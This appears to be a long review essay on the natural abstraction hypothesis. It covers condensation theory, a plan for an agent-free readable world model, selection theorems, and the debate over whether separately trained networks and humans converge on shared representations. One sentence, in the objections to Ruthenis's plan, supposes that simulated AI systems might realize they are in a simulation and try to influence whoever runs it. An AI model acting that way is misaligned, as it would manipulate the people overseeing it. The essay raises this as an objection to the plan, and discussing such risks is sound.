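An autoregressive model predicts each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words. It stores only what is new in each point, which is 12 bits for the first and 2 for any point whose cluster has already appeared. This compresses the data perfectly. But the model stores point 36 as a correction to a prediction from the other 35, so you must read all 100 bits to recover it, whereas you can recover point 1 from 12 bits only because it happens to come first.

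Some image generators turn a single random vector into a whole picture. Such a model has one block that affects every point, so answering any question requires 100 bits. The hierarchical model always meets the lower bound because it stores each piece of information with exactly the points it affects.

The table also shows why it matters that visitors can ask several questions at once. If they asked only about single points, storing every point separately would be perfect, and finding clusters would have no advantage. Demski finds the assumption of multiple questions hard to justify except by its results. He also objects that the theory counts what a clerk has to fetch but not how long the clerk then takes to compute the answer.

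In Gillen and Chiang's original version, even the hierarchical model uses slightly more bits than necessary. The excess is the uncertainty that remains about the latents you read once you have seen the points you asked about. For example, you can estimate a cluster's center fairly accurately from one point, but not exactly. Another latent is the clusters' common shape, which is round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. You learn almost nothing about the shape from a single point, so if the three shapes are equally likely, a question about one point takes about 1.6 bits more than it should. Asking about many points in a cluster removes most of this excess.

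### What two good condensations must share

A perfect condensation must let you rebuild the observables and meet two other conditions. First, you must be able to work out each latent from any single observable in its set. Second, once you know the latents above a given latent, learning that latent must give you no further information about any others except those below it. In the example, knowing one cluster's place within its group gives you no information about the other cluster's place.

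Some data can't meet these conditions. Suppose there are two fair coins and a lamp that lights up when they match. Any two of the three are independent, so there's nothing for a shared latent to hold, yet any two determine the third. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information. You could store just the coins and work out the lamp from them, but answering a question about the lamp alone would then require 2 bits instead of 1. You could also leave out either coin instead, so there are three equally good models, which differ in which variable is derived from the others.

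If two condensations of the same data are both perfect, then for any set A, Y_A and all the latents above it in either model together determine the corresponding latents in the other. The individual latents may still differ. For example, one model might record a cluster's position on the page, and another its distance and direction from the center of its group. Knowing that a cluster is slightly east of its group's center doesn't tell you where it is on the page unless you also know the group's position.

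Real condensations are imperfect, and some of the information in a concept ends up in neighboring concepts. Eisenstat's general theorem therefore sets an upper bound on how much of a bundle in one model cannot be recovered from a somewhat larger bundle in the other. This bound is useful only if the models are close enough to perfect, so *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes looser conditions, called almost perfect condensation. These conditions limit the number of latents and require each latent to be recoverable only from a large enough number of its observables, instead of from any one.

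His example is a collection of biased dice in which each observation is the total from rolling two of them. A die's bias can be learned from many totals but not from one. If the latents in two such models cover sufficiently different sets of observables, the latents should match one to one. If the sets are not different enough, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other.

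A random walk shows what this weaker agreement looks like. Suppose someone steps left or right at random every second. One model records the position halfway through the walk, then the positions halfway through each half, and so on. Another does the same but divides the walk at slightly different times. No latent in one model exactly matches a latent in the other, but a few recorded positions from one are enough to estimate any position in the other quite well. A person and a machine with models like these could still translate between their concepts, even though the concepts wouldn't match one to one.

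It's unclear how often even an almost perfect condensation exists in practice. Eisenstat sees reasons to doubt that the colors at different points of an ordinary visual scene have one. One difficulty is that concepts such as a tree and its branches are close in scale. You may need to look at a branch to get the shape of the tree, which makes information about the two hard to separate. This is a serious gap because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts like "tree" and "branch".

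### Converting between the two theories

Gillen and Chiang show that every natural latent gives a condensation. They put the natural latent in the slot for all the observables, put each observable in its own slot, and leave the rest empty. The error at most doubles, because mediation and redundancy both contribute to it. In the earlier example of two biased coins, the identity of the coin goes in the slot for all the observables. Answering a question about one batch of tosses then takes more information than necessary, and the excess is exactly the uncertainty about the coin that remains after that batch. Longer batches therefore give a better condensation.

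Conversely, one condensation gives many natural latents. For any set of observables, the collection of all latents that bear on more than one of them mediates between the observables. Gillen and Chiang call this collection a weak natural latent because you may need all but one of the observables to work it out. It meets the usual, stricter definition when the chosen observables have no further structure among them.

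In the simplified example, the points in one cluster share the ten bits that locate their group and cluster. These bits are an ordinary natural latent, and any one of the points determines all ten. If each cluster has nine points, the 18 points in a group share 14 bits, which locate the group and both its clusters. Any 17 of the points determine all 14 bits, but a single point doesn't, because it belongs to only one of the clusters. Wentworth and Lorell showed that two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, which is a special case of the agreement between condensations.

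Condensation gives a standard for judging concepts but no method for finding them. Checking every set of observables is impractical, since even 36 points have about 69 billion nonempty subsets. The theory also assumes a known probability distribution, while a learner has only the data from one world. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* sketches a version that replaces entropies with the lengths of pieces of a program. For a picture of two red squares on black, a good program would have one piece for red squares in general, one for each particular square, and others for the background and for combining everything. This version works poorly for very small pieces of information. In a random string in which 70% of the digits are 1s, each digit has an entropy of 0.88 bits, but a separate piece of program for it can't be shorter than one bit.

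### A world model with no agent attached

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, wants to go further and build a process that produces an entire world model in readable form. In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) doubts that people will solve the whole alignment problem in time and proposes this process as a way around it. The model would contain knowledge of the world but have no goals or ability to act. People could study it like a vast codebase combined with a physics textbook, looking for ways to decipher neural networks, enhance human intelligence or solve alignment itself.

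Ruthenis takes human understanding as a proof of concept. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, yet they understand economies and living bodies by breaking them into parts and the parts into smaller parts. If each step is simple given the previous ones, the world must have a structure that permits this. Some human knowledge is less orderly, such as the grammar rules that native speakers follow but can't state. Ruthenis allows for this and would settle for a world model that people understood as well as they understand their own.

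The plan relies on an argument about compression. The shortest complete description of a large body of data would contain no repetition. Anything that several parts had in common would appear once, at a higher level, and anything that several of those higher-level descriptions had in common would appear once at the level above. A powerful enough compressor, given enough varied data, should therefore learn the hierarchy of abstractions without anyone specifying what counts as an abstraction.

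The compressor might write this hierarchy in a code that nobody could read. Ruthenis would therefore measure the length of the description in a language that people already understand, such as Python. If an unfamiliar notation suited the universe better, the compressor could still use it, but it would first have to define the notation in Python, and the definition would count toward the total length. A definition that used a neural network would be long because it would have to list every parameter, and a billion parameters at 16 bits each take up two gigabytes. Ruthenis expects the shortest definition to be a chain of small steps, each simple given the ones before, which a reader could follow from Python to the new notation.

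This is the weakest part of the argument. In the table above, three of the four ways of storing the points take 100 bits for the whole picture, so the length of the stored data gives no reason to prefer the hierarchy. Demski points out that, in general, the shortest program for some data can be an incomprehensible mess. Eisenstat scored answers to many questions instead of total length partly to avoid this. Ruthenis can reply that the total length includes the program that decodes the data, and that a tangled decoder would be long. This reply works against a large neural network, but it doesn't rule out a short program full of obscure tricks. Ruthenis expects some such tricks and hopes that practical adjustments will deal with them.

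### Three unsolved subproblems

Ruthenis divides the work into three parts, which were at very different stages in September 2025.

Given the right low-level variables, the process has to find the hierarchy of abstractions above them. Ruthenis described this problem as highly tractable and the theory as well developed. The basic algorithm in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* resembles condensation. For every set of variables, it extracts what all of them have in common, removes anything that a larger set also shares, and deletes any result left empty.

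The algorithm also has to handle information that exists only in a combination of variables, as with the two coins and the lamp. Ruthenis considers such information essential to everyday concepts. You can't tell that something is a dog from any single atom in it, but you can from its skull, its bark or its DNA, provided you already know that you are looking at an ordinary animal and not a statue. When the algorithm adds variables for such combinations, it counts some information twice. Two independent bits contain 2 bits of information, but the algorithm describes them with three variables, the third recording whether they match. Calling the method "well developed" therefore seems generous, since it doesn't yet produce the shortest description, which was its goal, and it searches every subset, which is impractical for more than a few dozen variables.

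A process that learns concepts from data must recognize a familiar object however it appears in the data. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a small pattern called a glider moves diagonally. It remains the same glider even though the cells that form it change. Similarly, the same light-sensitive cells in your eye respond to a face at one moment and a door the next. Ruthenis calls this ability "truesight" and reported a solid conceptual understanding of it but no formal theory.

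**Assembling datasets.** Learning an abstraction requires many samples of the same structure, but you seem to need the abstraction already to recognize that the samples belong together. Someone studying fluids, for example, has to discover that it can be better to follow a parcel of water downstream than to watch a fixed point in the river. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about how to automate such choices, and *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, which covers them, is a self-described stub.

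### Objections and replies

Ruthenis offered up to $100 for any criticism that changed the plan. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in the comments that a good world model needs an agent to build it, because only something that wants things can tell which facts are worth finding. There is no end of things to learn, and you could spend a lifetime on the wrinkles in shirts alone, looking for theorems in their patterns or testing whether a sheep's diet affects how its wool creases.

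Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data, for example by supplying only data relevant to one question in biology. The model also wouldn't need to store every possible invention. Someone who knows about triangles and lightbulbs can imagine a triangular lightbulb when the need arises, and a human operator could combine the model's concepts in the same way. The operators would then supply the goals instead of the machine, as Ruthenis intends. But they would also have to do much of the search, and finding the right combination of known concepts is often the hard part of an invention.

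Another commenter, who works on program induction (the automatic discovery of programs that explain data), thought the plan would require a revolution in that field or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that a problem's difficulty depends on the tools available. Before cars, traveling at 120 km/h would have looked like a problem in horse breeding. The commenter, unpersuaded, replied that researchers in program induction already use neural networks and hierarchical concepts, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis called this a useful challenge but chose to answer it privately. On the public record, the commenter has the stronger argument. The analogy with cars shows that a new approach can make a hard problem easy, but Ruthenis hasn't yet shown that this approach does.

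A third objection is based on a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which shows that predicting more complex sequences requires a more complex program. Ruthenis accepts the theorem but points out that a complex thing can still be easy to navigate. For example, people can easily look things up in Wikipedia even though nobody can hold all of it in mind. This reply seems right, since the theorem sets a minimum length for a world model but doesn't restrict how well organized it can be.

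Keeping agents out of the model is harder. People shape much of the world, so a model that predicts the world well must predict people, and perhaps AI systems that might realize they are in a simulation and try to influence whoever is running it. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, as in a model of cell biology, which doesn't need them. Otherwise, he would represent them by summaries instead of simulating them in detail. The critic doubted that anyone could remove the traces of agents from the data without making the model unreliable.

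Someone else suggested working directly on a goal such as enhancing human intelligence, since a genetics textbook is easier to learn from than the shortest description of the data. Ruthenis responded that general methods often beat specialized ones, as large language models did in language processing. But the general methods that won had already worked at a small scale, and this one hasn't yet.

### What would count as evidence

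A good early test is to plant known concepts in artificial data and see whether a method recovers them. Kirchner did this with sequences of eight tokens, planting one concept that affected all eight, two that affected four each and four that each affected an adjacent pair. The method tested was a sparse autoencoder, which splits a neural network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. It scored 86% on a scale where storing each token separately scores 0% and the planted concepts score 100%.

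On another task, the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. The sparse autoencoder split this concept into separate features for particular words, and an older statistical method scored better. So the concepts a method finds depend partly on the form it is designed to find. Researchers can at least detect this with the conditioned score. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that low excess scores imply the main conditions for almost perfect condensation, except the limit on the number of latents, so researchers can check a proposed set of concepts by measuring its scores.

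Kirchner hadn't tested the agreement theorem, but suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts. If both scored well and found the same concepts for the same parts of the data, that would support the idea that the data determines the concepts. Agreement between two quite different methods would be stronger evidence, because two copies of one method may share its biases. A similar test for Ruthenis's plan would be to compress the same data in two programming languages and compare the resulting hierarchies.

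The plan also needs evidence that people can read the output. One test would be to give someone the world model of a system they have never seen and ask what will happen if one part changes. If their answers are much less accurate than a neural network's predictions, the readable model has lost something important. Researchers already try to learn world models as programs. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work mostly used simple environments with no randomness, plentiful data and human guidance. They set out to do it in a complex, random and dangerous environment that the agent explores without guidance. To support Ruthenis's larger claim, a system would also have to start from raw data, such as the cells of the Game of Life, and find the gliders without a list of objects to look for.

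## Do separately trained networks form the same representations?

Natural latents and condensation give conditions under which two minds must share concepts, but nobody has checked whether a large neural network's concepts of trees and dogs meet those conditions. A more direct approach is to compare the internal representations of networks that different people trained on different data. Researchers debated such measurements for much of 2026. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some similarity, based on what a network needs to do well at many tasks.

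### What a capable agent must encode

A selection theorem shows that any system that does well enough at some range of tasks must have a certain internal structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves one in which that structure is a world model.

Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. Before pushing it a hundred times, the robot must commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome, so as k rises from 0 to 100, its choice switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at about 70. You can therefore infer the door's probability from the robot's choices without examining its internals.

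The same trick works for every action in every state of the environment. If P is the true probability of some result and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is the shortfall from the best possible success rate. For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.07 of the truth. Agents that optimize only the very next step are an exception. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices reveal nothing useful about these probabilities.

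The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, never randomizes, and does well on every goal in the test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial views and randomness. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, drops all three assumptions and requires only that the agent do well on average. Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent must know the effects of its interventions, but they assumed much more about its performance.

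The game with the 90% coin and the 10% coin illustrates Nayebi's argument, which uses bets. Suppose an agent remembers only the last toss. It can't tell nine heads followed by a tail from ten tails in a row, so it makes the same bet after both. It wins half the time on average, while an agent with a longer memory wins 90% of the time. An agent whose overall shortfall is small can't make many mistakes like this, so its memory must separate most histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

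Nayebi also derives a kind of convergence. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same family of bets, and neither remembers any distinction that the bets don't require, their memory states match one to one. For bets on the next toss, both memories would record only whether heads or tails are ahead or the two are level.

This falls well short of showing that the two agents share concepts. It requires them to face the same tasks, and real networks remember much that their tasks don't require. The match between memory states can also be an arbitrary relabeling, which might be very hard to compute. The theorem about the door takes the list of possible states as given, so it can't show that two agents would divide the world into the same states. Alice and Bob from the coin game would both pass every test, even though their models differ.

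### Comparing two networks

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about real networks. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs, goals and kinds of data. A representation here is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. The main test gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better the language model, the more its representations resembled those of the vision models.

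The seventeenth number in one network's list has no connection with the seventeenth in another's, so instead of comparing the lists directly, you can compare which inputs each network places close together. The table shows three imaginary networks that each place eight things along a line.

| Network | Robin | Eagle | Sardine | Tuna | Car | Truck | Dinghy | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
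| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 100 | 101 | 103 | 104 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 100 | 101 | 3 | 4 | 103 | 104 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 100 | 103 | 101 | 104 |

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, or mKNN, is the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbors that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, networks A and B score 1, because both place the robin next to the eagle, the sardine next to the tuna, and so on. Networks A and C score 0, because C places the robin next to the sardine.

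Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole layout. For each network, you make a table K of how similar every pair of inputs is (the inner product of their representations, after subtracting the average representation). You then multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and scale the result so that identical layouts score 1:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

Each representation here is a single number, so CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Networks A and B score 0.004, because A puts the animals at one end and the machines at the other, while B separates land and air from water. Networks A and C score 0.999. The two measures therefore give opposite results about which networks are alike.

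Huh and colleagues mainly measured whether networks give each input the same nearest neighbors. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the original paper reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA, which compares global layout, so the evidence that networks converge on a global layout was weak from the start.

### Correcting for chance

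Unrelated networks can also get high CKA scores. Suppose two networks each spread 1,024 inputs evenly over 100 directions. If you pair up their inputs at random, CKA averages about 0.1, and with 500 directions it averages about 0.49. Larger networks tend to have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise even if they have nothing more in common. With ten neighbors, mKNN averages about 0.01 by chance, however wide the networks are.

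Searching for the best match also inflates similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper networks have more.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both problems. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this many times to find a threshold that chance alone would rarely exceed. They then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

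Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. The networks agreed on which inputs were nearby, but not on the distances to them. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighborhoods but not on a global layout, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

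In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbor measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. The tree is global, but you can compare two trees by checking which links they share, without comparing lengths. The overlap between trees remained after correcting for chance and generally grew with the networks' size, as the overlap between neighbors did.

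They then scored shared links by how closely their lengths matched. In a lenient version, a link whose length differed by 10% between the networks still received 91% of full credit, and the scores for neighbors and trees kept 86% and 83% of their original values. In a strict version, where a link with a 10% difference received practically no credit, both scores kept less than 6%. The trend with size also flattened as the test got stricter. This suggests that networks agree roughly, but far from exactly, on many distances.

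### Is the global trend really gone?

The most detailed reply came in October. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction for chance can itself remove a real trend. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.5 for a small network and 0.6 for a large one, and chance accounts for 0.1 of each. Correcting only those layers gives 0.44 and 0.56, so the large network still matches better. But the large network may have another, poorly matching layer where chance alone gives 0.4. Because Gröger and colleagues took the maximum over all layers in each shuffle, that layer would set the threshold, and the large network's score would fall to 0.33.

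Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models. Correcting the maximum changed this correlation from 0.89 to −0.02 for the BLOOMZ family, from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA and from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA-1, but hardly changed it for Pythia. When they instead chose a middle or final layer in advance, the correlation kept its sign after correction in all four families.

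This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. Two of the families had only three sizes, and three sizes fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the trend for LLaMA-1, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it wouldn't. Even the neighbor trend is less secure than it looked. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing representations. Without this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

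Shi and colleagues also question how much global structure the spanning tree captures, because every tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. The trees for networks A and B in the table share four of their seven links, and these are the four pairs of nearest neighbors. In real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the shared links. The other shared links were usually more common than expected by chance, but there was no clear evidence that they became more common in larger models.

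In 2026, Koepke and colleagues reported that neighbor overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of pictures. Shi and colleagues later measured it on sets of 256 to 16,384 pictures. The typical overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 9.1% to 0.85% as the sets grew. This is partly because the ten nearest pictures get closer as more pictures are added, so matching them requires finer distinctions. The overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbors grows in proportion to the set. Chance overlap also fell, from 3.9% to 0.06%, so the agreement on the largest set was tiny but still about 14 times what chance would give.

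Each doubling of the set cuts the overlap by about a third for a vision model paired with a language model, by about 14% for two vision models, and hardly at all for two copies of the same language model trained from different random starting points. Networks that learn from different kinds of data seem to agree on broad groupings but agree less on finer ones, which is a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis if everyday concepts depend on the finer ones.

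Shi and colleagues tested whether networks rank all the distances in the same order and differ only in scale, which might have made the disagreement harmless. They looked for the order-preserving curve that best converts one network's distances into another's. It explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did, so the networks differ in which things they represent as more alike.

More data won't always remove such differences. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. If one half of the network stretches the compressed data, the other half can undo the stretch, so the task doesn't determine how the compressed data is laid out. With ordinary training, none of their pairs of separately trained autoencoders met the agreement criteria for neighbors, distances or CKA, even in the limit of infinite data. With weight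 decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights, pairs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples, so the agreement depended on the training method and not on the data alone.

### Similarity before any training

The correction for chance tests whether two networks' representations are related, but not whether the networks learned that relationship. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness. They then ran the same comparison on untrained versions with random weights. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained networks and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

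Usama and Chang conclude that the networks' common architecture makes them similar and that training makes them less so. Their CKA scores aren't corrected for chance, which could account for part of the gap. Another comparison in the paper gives values between 0.83 and 0.90 for trained networks, presumably because it averages over different layers. But the result for neighbors is harder to dismiss, since chance has little effect on that measure. Anyone who attributes the similarity between two language models to the world should first show that untrained networks don't have it.

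This objection applies less to the comparison between pictures and captions. An untrained language model has hardly any way to place the captions "a terrier on a beach" and "a spaniel in the sea" as an untrained vision model places the matching photographs. The modest agreement between vision and language models is therefore stronger evidence of something learned than the much higher scores between two language models.

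Usama and Chang also split each network at the first layer from which one can predict whether the answer will be right. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They take this to mean that networks encode problems in similar ways but reason about them differently. The results are consistent with that interpretation, but later layers also prepare each model's particular output, which could make their representations differ even if the models reason in the same way.

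They also found that models' representations were more alike on problems most models failed (a similarity score of 0.897) than on those most solved (0.830), which is odd if models become alike by representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with scores of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic.

### Swapping parts and translating

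A more practical test is to connect part of one network to part of another and see whether they work together. In August 2026, Li, Ma and colleagues did this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, using networks that predict the results of actions. Each system had an encoder that turned video frames into numbers and a predictor that used past frames and actions to forecast the numbers for the next frame. They kept the encoders fixed and trained the predictors on five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or moving a rope.

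Some encoders were transformers, the design behind large language models, and one was a ResNet, an older design. Predictors with different transformer encoders generally became more alike during training, but those with the ResNet did not converge with them. The similarity usually dropped early in training and then rose again, so it wasn't simply inherited from the encoders. Predicting the same world evidently made some of the networks more alike, but not enough to overcome the difference between the transformer and ResNet designs.

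Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters between them. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded in 72% to 90% of trials. In a harder task with a wall, a hybrid succeeded 42% of the time when its early layers came from a system built on the DINOv2 encoder and its later layers from one built on the MAE encoder, but only 2% of the time when the order was reversed.

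Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the MAE system's weaker planning, since an adapter can't supply information that the early layers lack. A symmetric score such as CKA can't reveal this asymmetry, which resembles the one-way translation that Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees.

The adapters learned from examples, but translation is sometimes possible without matching pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates text embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent passages of text. It receives a collection of embeddings from each of two models, with no indication of which ones correspond. It learns to convert the first model's embeddings into ones that resemble the second model's and can be converted back to roughly the originals. For the best pairs of models, the cosine similarity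 between the translations and the true embeddings reached 0.92, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

This works only if the two collections have similar overall shapes, so its success is evidence of more than shared neighborhoods. But a matching shape doesn't guarantee correct translations. In the table, networks A and B occupy exactly the same eight positions, and a translator with only those positions to go on would match A's sardine with B's car. Vec2vec's mostly correct translations are therefore impressive. The test was a favorable one, though, since all the models represent text and probably learned from much of the same human writing. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) also describes the original method as compute-intensive and unstable to train, and gets comparable results with a linear map that needs less compute.

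### From geometry to concepts

The three networks in the table have more in common than either measure suggests. Each computes a thing's position from the same three attributes: whether it is a machine, whether it belongs in water and whether it is large. Network A adds 100 for a machine, 3 for water and 1 for size. Network B adds 3, 100 and 1, and network C adds 100, 1 and 3. You can work out all three attributes from a thing's position in any of the networks, so the networks contain the same information. Yet A and B have a CKA of almost zero, and A and C have no nearest neighbors in common, so a low score on either measure doesn't show that two networks lack a shared concept.

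Bangachev and colleagues propose that real networks are somewhat like this. In their account, a representation is roughly a sum of a few attributes, and networks share the attributes but weight them differently. Inputs with many attributes in common end up close together in any good network, while the global layout varies with the weights. In support, they find that networks often match better when you compare sparse features extracted from their representations instead of the representations themselves. Networks' representations also match better for common words than for rare ones, as you would expect if scarce data makes the representations of rare words noisy. If this account is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis could be true even if representations don't converge globally.

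High scores can hide differences in particular concepts because they average over many inputs. If only five of 1,024 pictures involve a broken promise, two networks can represent promises completely differently with hardly any effect on their score. Someone who needs a network to have a particular concept therefore has to test for that concept specifically.

Even if two networks had internal states that responded alike to every test picture, we could still doubt what those states represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state becomes active when a dog is present, and sometimes when a horse is present in bad light. It could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in bad light". A second network with the same pattern of activity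 doesn't help you decide, because the same ambiguity applies to it. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state, and how that use contributes to success or failure. If later layers use it to predict barking, and the prediction fails when the animal is a horse, there is some reason to call the response to the horse a mistake.

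## Do machine concepts match human ones?

Networks could share concepts with each other that no person has. To instruct a machine in human terms, we need its concepts to match ours, and several research groups have tested whether they do by giving people and machines the same task.

### Picking the odd one out

If you were asked to pick the odd one out of a tomato, some milk and a table, you would probably pick the table, because the other two are food. With wine in place of the table, you might pick the tomato. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) uses this example to explain why the task is useful. The third object sets the context for comparing the other two, so many triplets together reveal the many ways things can be alike.

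*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people online with those of two AI models. Each question involved three objects from a set of 1,854. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs of the objects, while GPT-3.5, which couldn't process images, got each object's name and a description.

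From each set of answers, Du and colleagues worked out 66 scales, such as how closely an object relates to animals or to food, that together predict which object gets picked. Scales for animals, food, technology and transport turned up in all three sets. Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's scales and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human scale. At 0.4, one scale accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, though Du and colleagues call correlations above that level strong.

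People had scales for red, white, black and tube-shaped things that the models lacked. The models made finer divisions by kind or use, with separate scales for vegetables, headwear and livestock. Gemini had no scale for red or black even though it had pictures, so a lack of pictures probably doesn't fully explain the colors missing from GPT-3.5. Both models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better.

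Similar answers don't guarantee similar internal representations. For a third model, Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found that the similarities between objects implied by its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the human ones, but the similarities between its internal representations of those objects had a correlation of only 0.42.

How well a model's concepts appear to match human ones also depends on the task used to compare them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variation in the similarities implied by people's choices. When the model rated the similarity of pairs directly, its ratings accounted for only 14%. People's answers were more consistent across tasks. A good match on one task is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stable concept.

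No model could predict human choices perfectly, because people disagree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the maximum accuracy at about 68%, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictions based on the internal representations of Meta's LLaMA3-70B fell short of that maximum.

### Categories and their best examples

Most people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests more than 40 language models against classic psychology experiments from the 1970s. These experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, including both the categories people use and how typical they consider each member.

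Shani and colleagues clustered each model's internal representations of the words without using the human categories. They then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, from 0 for a chance-level match to 1 for a perfect one. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large scored 0.60, equaling or beating models a hundred times its size.

The models matched human judgments of typicality much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item was to its category inside each model, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with human ratings. The rank correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT.

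This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. People judge how typical a bird is from attributes such as size, flight and song. A model might represent all of these but weight them differently than people do when you reduce the comparison to a single distance. The three imaginary networks that placed animals and vehicles along a line differed in this way. A better test would check separately whether the model represents each attribute.

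Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to state an item's category to the spread of the items within each category. Lower scores are better, and the models' clusters always score lower than the human categories. But they measure spread as distance between the models' own representations, and the clustering algorithm chooses clusters to keep that spread small, so the human categories had little chance of scoring better.

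Broad agreement between machine and human categories is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out disagreement about borderline cases. A machine might agree with people that chairs and tables are furniture but disagree about rugs or pianos. It would then follow most instructions about furniture correctly but make mistakes when they involved these borderline items.

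### Comparing models with brains

Brain scans let researchers compare people with language models without relying on what people say. A volunteer reads or listens to a story in a scanner, and researchers give the same story to a language model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity in each part of the brain from the model's internal activity, and test it on new material. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies comparing brains with language models, 22 of which used this method.

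Several of the studies found that larger models predict brain activity better, but a larger model also gives the formula more numbers, or dimensions, to work with. In one of the studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After they adjusted for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another study found that a model trained on 100 million words did almost as well as models trained on billions, so the match doesn't keep improving as models learn more.

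López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless regard the evidence as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, under which brains and models converge on one picture of reality. That seems to overstate the evidence. One study shows that a match remains after you remove the effects of individual words and of skill at predicting the next word, so the models probably share something more with the brain. But we can't tell from a formula that predicts brain activity which shared concepts, if any, make it work.

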